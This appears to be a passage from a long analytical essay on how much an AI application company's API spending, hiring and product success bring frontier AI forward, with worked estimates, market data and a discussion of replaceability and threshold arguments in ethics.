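Habryka thought the outcome was much less certain. No lab other than Anthropic had built its own RLHF training process, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without his work, and that ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. (Habryka also accused defenders of RLHF research of making inconsistent claims about replaceability.)

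Christiano's post gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first but catch up faster once they realise their mistake. He thinks this cancels most of the delay. If he is right, an early demonstration speeds up AI less than the early spending implies.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano asked Habryka how much total investment he had in mind. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and which products succeeded, and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of the product share to be responsible for $10 billion of investment. He found this plausible, and said that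 even 40% wouldn't seem crazy.

Another commenter thought the total was much too high, arguing that if four big technology companies had each invested $50 billion, each would have needed to hire around 55,000 people, a large part of its existing workforce. But Habryka estimates ChatGPT's effect as a share of the total, so a lower total wouldn't change the percentage much. The percentage is the product of three guesses, which give a low estimate of 2% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08) and a high estimate of 5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20).

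Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He had assumed Habryka meant a narrower kind of investment, of which $10 billion would be a much larger share. He estimated that such an increase could make general AI arrive one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if it lasted only a year.

Habryka's figures agree well with the x/g formula. With fourfold annual growth, a lasting increase of 2% saves about 5 days and one of 5% saves about 13. An addition that lasts one year puts the labs 4 to 10 days ahead at the end of that year, but only 1 to 2.5 days ahead a year later. The agreement depends on the growth rate, though. Fourfold growth describes frontier labs' compute, and Habryka's total included a lot of spending that probably grew more slowly. With twofold growth, a lasting increase of 2% to 5% would save 11 to 26 days.

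Investment wasn't the only route. Christiano's estimate for the whole release, including its other effects, was one to four weeks. Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks. Three assumptions produce most of the difference:

- **How directly the money aims at general AI.** Habryka thought that each dollar ChatGPT attracted would speed up general AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. For example, if 10% of all AI investment pays for frontier research but 40% of the new money does, the multiplier is four. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks.
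- **Race effects.** Habryka allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. A small chance can matter a lot to an average: a 10% chance of a 40-week speedup adds four weeks.
- **How contingent history is.** Christiano thinks that technology mostly follows from fundamentals, such as how good the models are, so someone else would soon have had a similar success. Habryka thinks that more depends on particular events.

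The third assumption probably matters most, because it limits the other two. If GPT-4 would have prompted the same reaction from rivals and investors three and a half months later, ChatGPT can have brought general AI forward by at most about 15 weeks, and by that much only if all later progress depended on the reaction. An effect of 8 weeks would require more than half of progress to have depended on it, which is hard to believe, since Microsoft was already negotiating and OpenAI was already preparing its next model. But if the reaction would otherwise have come a year later, Habryka's range requires only 15% to 31% of progress to have depended on it.

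Christiano's range therefore seems more likely for the acceleration itself. Habryka also worried about more companies in the race, particularly ones he considered less careful, and about their lobbying against regulation. Another commenter thought large companies might instead support rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that a sudden wave of products could alarm the public enough to slow AI down. An estimate based on investment includes neither possibility.

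### Fitting the effects into the total variation

During the exchange, Christiano proposed testing claims of this kind by adding up the effects credited to each cause. Many things affected AI investment in 2023, including OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3. If someone credits each with a large effect, the total may far exceed how much investment could plausibly have varied, which would mean they are giving some causes too much credit.

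He later corrected the arithmetic. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, but their effect sizes don't. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, which gives a variance of 100², or 10,000. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion contributes a variance of 10², or 100, so a hundred such causes could account for the total, compared with only ten if effect sizes added up. The hundred effects don't add up to $1 trillion because some raise investment while others lower it.

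This correction makes Habryka's $10 billion easier to defend. If the standard deviation due to products is $50 billion to $125 billion, a $10 billion effect accounts for only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, or (10/125)² to (10/50)², rather than the 8% to 20% he thought he needed. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the maths slightly wrongly.

Passing the test shows only that ChatGPT could have had this effect. The test is more useful for rejecting claims. If a thousand AI startups each claimed to have moved investment by $10 billion, independent effects of that size would give a standard deviation of √1,000 × $10 billion, or about $316 billion. That is more than Habryka's entire lower estimate for 2023, so most of the claims would have to be wrong.

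ChatGPT and GPT-4 were partly substitutes in their effect on investment, since whichever came first would have surprised investors and made the other less surprising. Removing either one would therefore have changed investment less than its apparent effect suggests.

### Whether coding assistants led labs to build coding agents

Coding assistants are a closer comparison for most builders. GitHub Copilot, one of the first, belongs to Microsoft and ran on a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, according to Fast Company Middle East. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that nobody expected AI to make coding easy and that Copilot was when he felt "there's something afoot". *The Bet That Changed Everything*, an account of his talk by the venture capital firm Madrona, credits this conviction with deepening Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

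Nadella has also given other explanations. In the same talk, he said Microsoft decided to bet on OpenAI when OpenAI turned to language models. In an interview quoted by OnMSFT, he said he became a believer when GPT-3 turned out to be good at coding. Microsoft had invested its first $1 billion in 2019, before Copilot existed. If the model's abilities convinced him, he would probably have invested without Copilot, though Copilot may have made those abilities easier to see.

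Cursor is a better test because an independent startup built it on other companies' models. It became popular in 2024 using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by January 2025 its maker, Anysphere, had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*. OpenAI approached Anysphere about a deal in 2024 and again in 2025, and met with more than 20 companies that work on AI coding. By April 2025, OpenAI was discussing buying Windsurf for about $3 billion.

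OpenAI was willing to pay about 30 times Cursor's annual revenue for one of Cursor's smaller rivals. Fortune (2025) described coding startups as one of the hottest categories in technology, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion. This looks like a demonstration effect, in which Cursor's success attracted buyers and investors, but little of the money paid for research compute. A lab that buys a startup pays the startup's shareholders, and money invested in coding startups reaches labs mainly through API bills.

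The evidence that Cursor led labs to build their own coding agents is weaker. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, says in Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* that the way it turned out "was not intentional at all". After joining Anthropic, he tried Clide, a slow internal research tool that could write code from a description of the task, and was amazed that it worked. He later built a small chat program to experiment with Anthropic's API, gave it some of Clide's abilities, and found it surprisingly useful.

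Cherny was explaining only where the idea came from, and that doesn't depend on Cursor. Engineers at a lab use coding tools all day, so they don't need a startup to tell them that such tools are valuable. But Cursor's sales could have influenced Anthropic's decision to sell the product and how many people it assigned to it, especially since Anthropic could see how much Claude usage those sales generated.

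Anthropic released Claude Code in late February 2025. The publication Every says OpenAI responded two months later with Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and then with a web version in May. Sam Altman said OpenAI released Codex CLI for a different reason, to make its new models, which he called very good at coding, easier to use. OpenAI was also negotiating to buy the coding startup Windsurf that week, so competition from startups and Anthropic, along with better models, could all have contributed to the release.

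A year later, the competition was mainly between labs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) describes a fierce battle between OpenAI and Anthropic, in which most businesses see Claude Code as the leader. Cursor probably brought some of this spending forward, perhaps by a few months, but the labs had strong reasons of their own to build coding agents. A few months could matter more for coding agents than for most products, because labs also use them in their own research.

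### Why most applications have little effect of this kind

A demonstration effect is most likely when a product is the first of its kind, its success is widely visible, and that success surprises investors. Most applications meet none of these conditions, but ChatGPT met all three.

Being first matters because once one product has shown that a market exists, later products add little evidence of demand. OpenAI talked to more than 20 coding companies, but most of them probably added little to the evidence from Cursor's growth. Similarly, a new literature-review assistant won't reveal the market for such tools, because Elicit and its rivals already serve it.

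Visibility matters because investors can't respond to a success they don't know about. Millions of people could try ChatGPT, while an assistant sold mainly to drug companies may be known only to its customers and its own investors. Those investors can still tell others, and large funding rounds are often public, so a little-known product can become widely known later.

A successful AI product is now less likely to surprise investors. In 2022, many investors doubted that language models would make money. By late 2026, they wanted far more Anthropic shares than they could get, so one more profitable application was unlikely to change their minds. A given amount of money also matters less than it did. Habryka's $10 billion was 2% to 5% of his total for 2023, but it is about 1% of five big technology companies' annualized capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. A surprising failure can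 also drive capital away.

Suppose an application proves a new market, and similar startups receive $1 billion a year six months earlier than they otherwise would. If they spend half of that on APIs, the labs receive an extra $250 million in total. At the middle values of s and v, this buys about $88 million of research compute. If the labs' research spending quadruples each year and general AI is two years away, Cotton-Barratt's rule implies that general AI arrives about half an hour sooner.

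A larger success might have a tenth of ChatGPT's effect. That would be about a day and a half if ChatGPT's effect was two weeks, which is near the middle of Christiano's range.

Few builders can expect either outcome. If a builder has a one in 1,000 chance, the expected speedup is about two seconds in the first case and two minutes in the second. The example company's revenue, which buys about $525,000 of research compute a year, also produces a speedup of about two minutes. A chance of one in 50, which might be reasonable for a highly visible product with no predecessor, raises the expected speedups to 35 seconds and 40 minutes. Such a builder could speed up frontier AI much more by influencing rivals and investors than through its API spending.

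## A worked estimate for three sizes of company

The literature-review company pays frontier labs $10 million a year. The table gives four estimates of the resulting time shift, each found by multiplying the factors in the chain. The first uses round illustrative numbers, and the second uses the middle values from the earlier sections. The last two set every factor to the end of its range that gives the smallest shift and the largest shift, respectively.

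| Step | Illustrative | Middle values | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API bill (A) | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share the labs would have received anyway (r) | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Net frontier revenue per year | $2 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Research compute per net dollar (s + v) | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.25 + 0.1 | 0.05 + 0 | 0.5 + 0.8 |
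| Extra research compute per year | $1.6 million | $525,000 | $25,000 | $3.9 million |
| All labs' research compute (C) | $100 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | $60 billion |
| Growth rate (g) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Time shift | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | 49 minutes |

With the middle values, a given level of AI capability arrives about two minutes sooner because the company exists. The speedup is three times as large with the illustrative numbers, mostly because each net dollar is then assumed to buy 80 cents of research compute instead of 35.

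Some products and labs fall outside these ranges. The first product of its kind might have an r of 0.5. The sum s + v could reach 3 if extra revenue attracted capital at the rate OpenAI raised it in March 2026, about $5 per dollar of revenue, and half of that capital went to research compute. With C at $100 billion and fourfold growth, the more extreme cases look like this:

| | s + v = 0.2 | s + v = 3 |
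| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.95 | 23 seconds | 6 minutes |
| r = 0.5 | 4 minutes | 57 minutes |

Even the largest of these is under an hour.

### Keeping a share of a growing market

All these results assume the company keeps its share of a growing market until the capability arrives. If the labs' research spending quadruples every year, the company's API bill has to quadruple too, reaching $40 million after one year and $160 million after two.

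Some customers' spending has grown that fast. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means existing customers as a group were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that was an exceptional year, and the number of academics may limit how much an assistant for them can grow.

Suppose the bill instead stays at $10 million and the capability is two years away. The company then adds about $1 million of research compute in total, while the labs' annual spending grows to $1.6 trillion. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, the capability arrives about 20 seconds sooner instead of two minutes. If the bill doubles each year, the answer is about 45 seconds. (Fourfold growth may not last that long. If the labs' spending only doubles each year, the flat bill saves about 80 seconds.)

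### A nonprofit tool and a billion-dollar customer

The chain is proportional to the API bill, so the other two sizes need no new calculation:

| API bill per year | Illustrative | Middle values | Smallest to largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 4 seconds | 1 second | 0.02 to 29 seconds |
| $10 million | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 seconds to 49 minutes |
| $1 billion | 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.5 minutes to 3.4 days |

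The value of r may differ among the three. A nonprofit might serve people who would not otherwise pay for AI, such as volunteers or researchers with no software budget. With an r of 0.5, its effect would be about four seconds instead of one.

The growth assumption is hardest to believe for the largest company. Its API bill would have to reach $16 billion within two years, nearly half of what Anthropic earned from all its customers in the year to September 2026. If the bill stayed at $1 billion, the middle estimate would fall from 3.3 hours to about 35 minutes.

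### How much the largest customers pay

According to Financial Express, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026. More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. If the example company used only Claude, it would be one of Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers. Many of the others presumably use Claude for their own work and don't sell an application.

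OpenAI gives its customer figures in tokens and hasn't disclosed what share of its revenue comes from any one customer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that more than 9,000 organisations have each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and that nearly 200 have passed a trillion. For scale, a trillion tokens would cost $2 million to $10 million at the list prices Sacra gives for Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 5.5, depending on the mix of input and output.

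Anthropic's two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), which works out to about $550 million each. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together made up about 25%, or $8.3 billion. At an annual rate, that averages $2.2 billion for each of the five.

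Anthropic depends less on these customers than it did. Sacra's figures imply that the top five customers generated 21% of third-quarter revenue. If the same five companies were the largest customers throughout, their share in the first half of the year must have been about 29%.

Anthropic doesn't name any of these customers. The best-known guess comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*, in which unnamed sources attribute about $1.2 billion of a $4 billion revenue milestone in 2025 to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. That would be 30%, but VentureBeat also says "nearly a quarter", which fits only if the total is the $5 billion Anthropic had reached by the time of the article. The two customers in the prospectus, at 12% each, add up to about the lower figure, so they may well be Cursor and Copilot, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

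It is even less clear who the top five were in 2026. They could include companies that use Claude in-house, or the cloud companies themselves. Anthropic's filing describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Cursor's API bill isn't public. Its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion in April, according to The Decoder, and the company relied mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a bill of $1 billion or more is plausible. But revenue is a poor guide to what the labs receive, because some of it pays for staff and some of the work runs on Cursor's own models.

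If an average member of the top five were an application company, the middle values would give a time shift of about seven hours. A customer that spent $550 million in 2025 would give the same result if the labs' spending on research compute has quadrupled since then, because $550 million was then as large a fraction of that spending as $2.2 billion is now. The formula depends on this fraction, not on the customer's share of Anthropic's revenue. A customer that grew from $550 million to $2.2 billion would have kept the same fraction while its share of Anthropic's revenue fell from 12% to about 5%.

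Customers this large can also leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. If one of them moves a billion dollars from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI may put more of it into research than Anthropic would have.

### Which factors matter most

Dividing the top of each range by the bottom shows how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty:

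| Factor | Range | Top ÷ bottom | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s + v | 0.05 to 1.3 | 26 | 65% |
| 1 − r | 0.05 to 0.3 | 6 | 20% |
| g | 0.7 to 2.5 | 3.6 | 10% |
| C | $60 billion to $150 billion | 2.5 | 5% |

The last column assumes that each range is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution and that the factors are independent. The variances of the factors' logarithms then add, and s + v accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Better data on what labs spend would hardly narrow the estimate, but it would help to know how much a lab's research spending responds to an additional dollar, which nobody has measured.

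Multiplying the four ratios in the third column gives about 1,400, which is the ratio between 49 minutes and 2 seconds. But the product would reach 49 minutes or 2 seconds only if all four factors were at their extremes together. If the median is two minutes, the 90% interval for the product runs from about 16 seconds to 15 minutes.

The mean is a little over four minutes, which is higher than the median, as in Dickens's model. For a simpler case, suppose four factors are each independently equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Their median product is 1, since halvings and doublings tend to cancel out. But the product is 16 if all four are 2 and falls only to 1/16 if all four are 0.5. Each factor has a mean of 1.25, so the mean product is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4.

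A builder who wants to know what probably happened should use the median. Someone weighing the expected harm of acceleration against an expected benefit should use the mean, even though the true value is below the mean about three times out of four.

### Factors that move together

The factors aren't independent. A product that expands the market has a low r and is also more likely to impress investors, because they can see that the lab's added revenue wasn't taken from another of its customers.

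Suppose a builder sees an 80% chance that its product is one of many similar ones, with an r of 0.95 and a v of zero, and a 20% chance that it opens a new market, with an r of 0.5 and a v of 0.8. If s is 0.25 in both cases, the time shift is 28 seconds in the first and 20 minutes in the second, for a weighted average of 4.4 minutes. If the builder averages r and s + v separately before multiplying, which treats them as independent, the estimate falls by half to 2.2 minutes.

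Other correlations make the estimate less extreme. When investors are enthusiastic about AI, v is high, but the labs also spend more and grow faster. Raising only v, from 0.1 to 0.8, triples the middle estimate to six minutes. If C also rises to $150 billion and growth to fivefold a year, the estimate rises only to about 3.4 minutes.

The easiest way to handle this is to write a few complete scenarios, each with values that could plausibly occur together, calculate the time shift in each, and average the shifts, weighted by probability.

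### Adding talent and demonstration effects

This table uses the middle values for revenue and the earlier illustrative cases for talent and demonstration effects, with a plus sign for acceleration:

| Route | $100,000 nonprofit | $10 million company | $1 billion company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API revenue | +1 second | +2 minutes | +3.3 hours |
| Product engineers (3, 20 or 1,000) | −5 to +7 seconds | −30 to +50 seconds | −26 to +42 minutes |
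| 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a new market six months early | +2 seconds | +2 seconds | +2 seconds |

For the nonprofit, staff could matter more than API spending, and the total effect could be to delay frontier AI. Each $1 million of annual API spending speeds up frontier AI by about 12 seconds, while each product engineer speeds it up or delays it by about 2 seconds. So a builder who spends less than about $200,000 a year on APIs per engineer can't assume that API spending has the larger effect.

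Scarce researchers change the balance much more. Losing four of them to a startup would delay frontier AI by an hour or two, which would outweigh the speedup from the $10 million company's revenue many times over, but not the speedup from the $1 billion company's.

The demonstration effect outweighs the effect of revenue only if a big success is likely enough. Opening a new market six months early would speed up frontier AI by about half an hour, so the $10 million company would need about a 7% chance of doing so for the expected speedup to match the speedup from its revenue. A success with a tenth of ChatGPT's effect would speed up frontier AI by about a day and a half, so the same company would need only a one in 1,000 chance of that. The $1 billion company would need about a 10% chance of this larger success, and the nonprofit would need a one in 100,000 chance.

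The nonprofit's API bill looks almost irrelevant next to that last figure, though nobody can distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a small builder should consider whether its product is new and visible before it considers its API bill.

### What a builder can measure

A builder can't observe C, g or a lab's budget decisions, but it knows its own customers and bills better than any outsider does.

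- **What new customers used before.** The best time to ask is at sign-up, when they still remember.
- **What customers would use instead.** The company can ask current customers what they would do if the product closed next month, and ask those who cancel what they switched to. It should weight the answers by each customer's API cost.
- **Whether customers already pay a lab.** The type of plan matters here. Claude Pro costs a fixed $20 a month, but Sacra reports that usage on the self-service enterprise plan costs the same as API calls, so a drug company that moved its work there would still pay for it.
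- **API cost per task.** A rival's bill is private, but a builder can run the same 50 reviews the way a simpler product might, with whole papers and the largest model, and compare the cost.
- **Where the bill goes.** The builder should split its spending by lab and by whether it pays the lab directly.
- **Growth of the bill.** The builder should compare it with the growth of the labs' research compute.
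- **Where staff come from and go.** The company can ask new staff whether they had an offer to work on frontier models, and keep track of who leaves for such a job.

The payment route can make a large difference. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) includes an analysis of the company's accounts suggesting that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold for Anthropic in 2025. The fee seems to have risen since. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that 48% of its revenue, or $7.8 billion, came through cloud companies. If those companies received the whole increase, they kept about 35 cents per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic has about 50 cents left after the fee and serving costs instead of 85, which lowers the upper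 estimate of s from about 0.47 to 0.27.

Survey questions should cover customers' next best choice, since how much they need AI doesn't reveal it. In a poll by the software company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% of executives said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service. Companies that dependent would surely find a replacement, which suggests a high r, but the poll doesn't show whether they would spend the money on another frontier lab or an open-weight model.

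A randomised waiting list would give better evidence than any survey, because it would measure what people actually spend instead of what they guess they would spend. The company could admit half of its new applicants immediately and the other half a month later, then compare what the two groups spent on other AI tools during that month. The company would lose some sales, and the comparison would measure only short-run behaviour.

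These measurements narrow the range for the time shift only a little. Suppose 85 of 100 customers with similar API costs say they would move to another product that pays frontier labs the same amount. Sampling error alone leaves r between about 0.79 and 0.91, which is much narrower than 0.7 to 0.95. But the 90% interval for the time shift shrinks only from 16 seconds–15 minutes to 19 seconds–13 minutes, because s + v is still uncertain.

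Knowing which lab receives the money helps more. If the company pays only Anthropic, v is about zero for now. Together with the survey, this lowers the middle estimate to about 1.4 minutes and narrows the interval to between 20 seconds and 6 minutes.

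## The argument that one builder's effect is negligible

A builder who learns that their company brings general AI forward by a few minutes may ignore the effect for any of three reasons, which people often confuse. The effect may be too small to matter, it may be zero because someone else would have built the same product, or it may be real but not the builder's moral responsibility.

People who pay for chatbots often argue that their payments are too small to matter. In a comment on *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user tells others not to worry about paying "an evil company" $20 a month to be more productive, and suggests treating the payment as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground. No lab would change its plans over that amount, and the subscriber may get many hours of useful work in return.

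The argument from replaceability works best for a product with close rivals, since the labs would have received nearly the same money without it.

The strongest version of the moral argument is that the builder sells people something useful, the lab's managers decide how to spend its revenue, and nobody ends up worse off than if the builder had stayed out of the market.

None of these claims implies the others. A two-minute effect is small but not zero. An act can be wrong even if someone else would have done the same thing, and someone who welcomes faster AI could have a large effect without believing they had done anything wrong.

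### Small effects and large stakes

Whether a few minutes matter depends on how many lives a year's delay would save. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. A year's delay would then save 8 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, and if general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would also lead to 6 million deaths. A year's delay would therefore save a net 2 million lives, or almost four per minute. At that rate, the example company's average time shift of about four minutes would result in a net loss of about 15 lives.

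The product's benefits have to be counted in lives too. If the assistant helps a company finish a drug a week sooner, and the drug saves 1,000 lives a year, the assistant saves about 19 lives, which slightly outweighs the harm. But if a year's delay would reduce the risk by a full percentage point, speeding up frontier AI by four minutes would lead to about 560 deaths, and the drug would have to arrive about seven months sooner to offset that.

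The sign can also change. With the original risk figure, if general AI would prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, arriving four minutes sooner would save about 170 lives. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect advanced AI to produce medical cures that greatly extend people's lives, and they want it to arrive sooner.

These numbers are invented, but any plausible set would show that a tiny share of an enormous total can be large by one company's standards. The effect is negligible only if it is small compared with the other things the builder could change. The 19 lives also count in full only if no rival assistant would have sped up the drug, so a builder who discounts the harm because a rival would have caused it anyway has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

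### Whether the course of technology is fixed

Some people apply the replaceability argument to AI as a whole. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order no matter what anyone chooses.

Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, they found irrigation, currency and a tax bureaucracy much like Spain's.

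This is good evidence that inventors are highly replaceable, but it concerns what people invent rather than exactly when they invent it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle ran his in April, so without von Ohain the world might have waited a month longer. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. They also estimate that enough computing capacity to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, so money could have moved the date by minutes or even months.

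In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes even the claim about what people invent. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that the ancient Greeks built an analogue computer whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century. He also cites renewable energy as an example of deliberate steering, since governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He considers Mechanize's position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people failed to develop didn't offer a decisive advantage.

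According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the power industry influenced consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. But households would have had refrigerators either way, so it may be much easier to change a technology's form than to prevent the technology.

Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit people if its goal is inevitable. Someone can believe that full automation is coming and still want it sooner, which weakens the objection. Barnett and colleagues take roughly this position, and they end by inviting engineers to help speed up automation. The invitation makes sense only if those engineers can affect the timing, so the essay gives a builder no reason to think that its own effect on timing is zero.

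Even if an outcome is inevitable, people don't necessarily have equally little influence on how it comes about. *Human agency at stake*, an essay from a related debate, accepts that automation is inevitable but notes that if influence follows a power law, some people's actions matter far more than others'. The typical builder's effect would then be well below the average.

### Funding that comes in lumps

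Labs order chips in large clusters rather than $375,000 worth at a time, so most builders' revenue probably changes no decision. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, describes the philosopher Julia Nefsky's doubts about using expected value in such cases. She notes that an individual has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very small difference.

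*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends the use of expected value with the example of a shopper who buys a chicken. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect and one causes a farm to raise 25 more chickens. The shopper doesn't know which purchase hers is, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens. Her expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

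More generally, suppose *n* people's acts together do harm *B* and produce benefits *g*, and one unknown act triggers the whole harm. If each act is equally likely to be the trigger, its expected harm is *B*/*n*. Its share of the benefits is *g*/*n*, so its expected harm exceeds its benefit whenever *B* exceeds *g*.

Suppose a lab buys another $250 million of research compute a year each time its annual revenue rises by $1 billion. The example company's $1.5 million of net frontier revenue has a 0.15% chance of triggering such a purchase, so it adds an expected $375,000 of research compute, the same amount as if the lab spent 25 cents of every extra dollar on compute. About one such company in 670 triggers a purchase, which brings general AI forward by about 16 hours, and the other 669 have no effect.

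A builder's revenue almost certainly made no difference, and the builder may feel innocent on learning this, but it couldn't have known that when it decided to build. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns from green to yellow just before the purchase that will trigger an order. A shopper who sees green can buy without adding to the harm, but real shops have no such light, and labs don't tell their customers how close they are to ordering another cluster.

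Kagan's result also depends on the type of threshold. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes thresholds that recur at regular intervals from those that occur only once. The thresholds for the butcher's crate orders and a growing lab's purchases recur, so one is always fairly near. The threshold for a struggling lab's survival occurs only once and may be very near or very far.

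For example, suppose a lab will fail if its revenue this year is below $20 billion, and that failure would remove $10 billion of research compute a year. Its revenue follows a bell curve centred on the forecast, with a standard deviation of $5 billion. If the forecast is exactly $20 billion, an extra $1.5 million has about a 1 in 8,400 chance of saving the lab, which is worth an expected $1.2 million of research compute a year. If the forecast is $35 billion, the chance is about 1 in 750,000 and the expected effect is $13,000 a year.

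### Slack between revenue and research

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real supply chains often resemble the case where the threshold is far away. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average. But given Richard's sales history, sales will almost certainly stay far below 18,000. If they follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, buying one shirt adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt to production on average.

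Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some surplus, which may end up as dog food, and this surplus can absorb one shopper's choice before it affects how much a farm produces. He stresses that the surplus has to be reliable but doesn't have to be large. Some producers also respond very little to price. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government, for example, tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a slightly higher price for beef doesn't lead them to raise more.

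Frontier labs have both kinds of slack. A lab that already buys every chip it can get is like a rancher who has filled his permits, and a cash reserve as large as Anthropic's can absorb any small loss of revenue. Budolfson's argument therefore probably holds for a single year.

However, the comparison with T-shirts fails over several years. Richard's shirts fall apart after a month, so an unsold shirt can't affect what he prints later, but a lab can save this year's extra revenue and spend it next year or the year after. This kind of slack therefore mostly delays the effect rather than removing it, unless the lab never spends the money on research.

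*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the same philosophy blog, replies differently to Budolfson. It recommends asking how many people would have to change their behaviour to use up the slack. Suppose 2,000 builders would have to stop paying a lab before it cut a single order. If only 20 would ever consider quitting, it is futile for each of them and for all 20 together, so what is best for one builder doesn't conflict with what is best for the group. If around 2,000 might quit, nobody knows exactly how many will, so each has a real chance of being the one whose quitting triggers the cut.

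Slack can therefore justify doing nothing, but only with evidence about a particular lab's finances and about how many other builders might act. Being one of thousands of builders isn't enough by itself to justify it.

### Replaceability and personal responsibility

The philosophical debate about replaceability has mostly concerned jobs. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) extends the argument about the replaceable surgeon to morally controversial jobs. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and donate most of her salary. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it, and that person would probably cause at least as much pollution and give away much less. If so, her taking the job makes nobody worse off and some people better off. He also gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran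 munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than his replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

Under this argument, Sophie may take a harmful job only if she would do no more harm than her replacement, or if the harm is an unintended side effect of doing much more good. MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing.

A builder who adopts this defence can't simply assume that someone else would have launched a similar product. A job vacancy is usually a single position, which the employer will try to fill. But if a builder decides not to launch a seventh literature-review assistant, nobody has to launch one instead.

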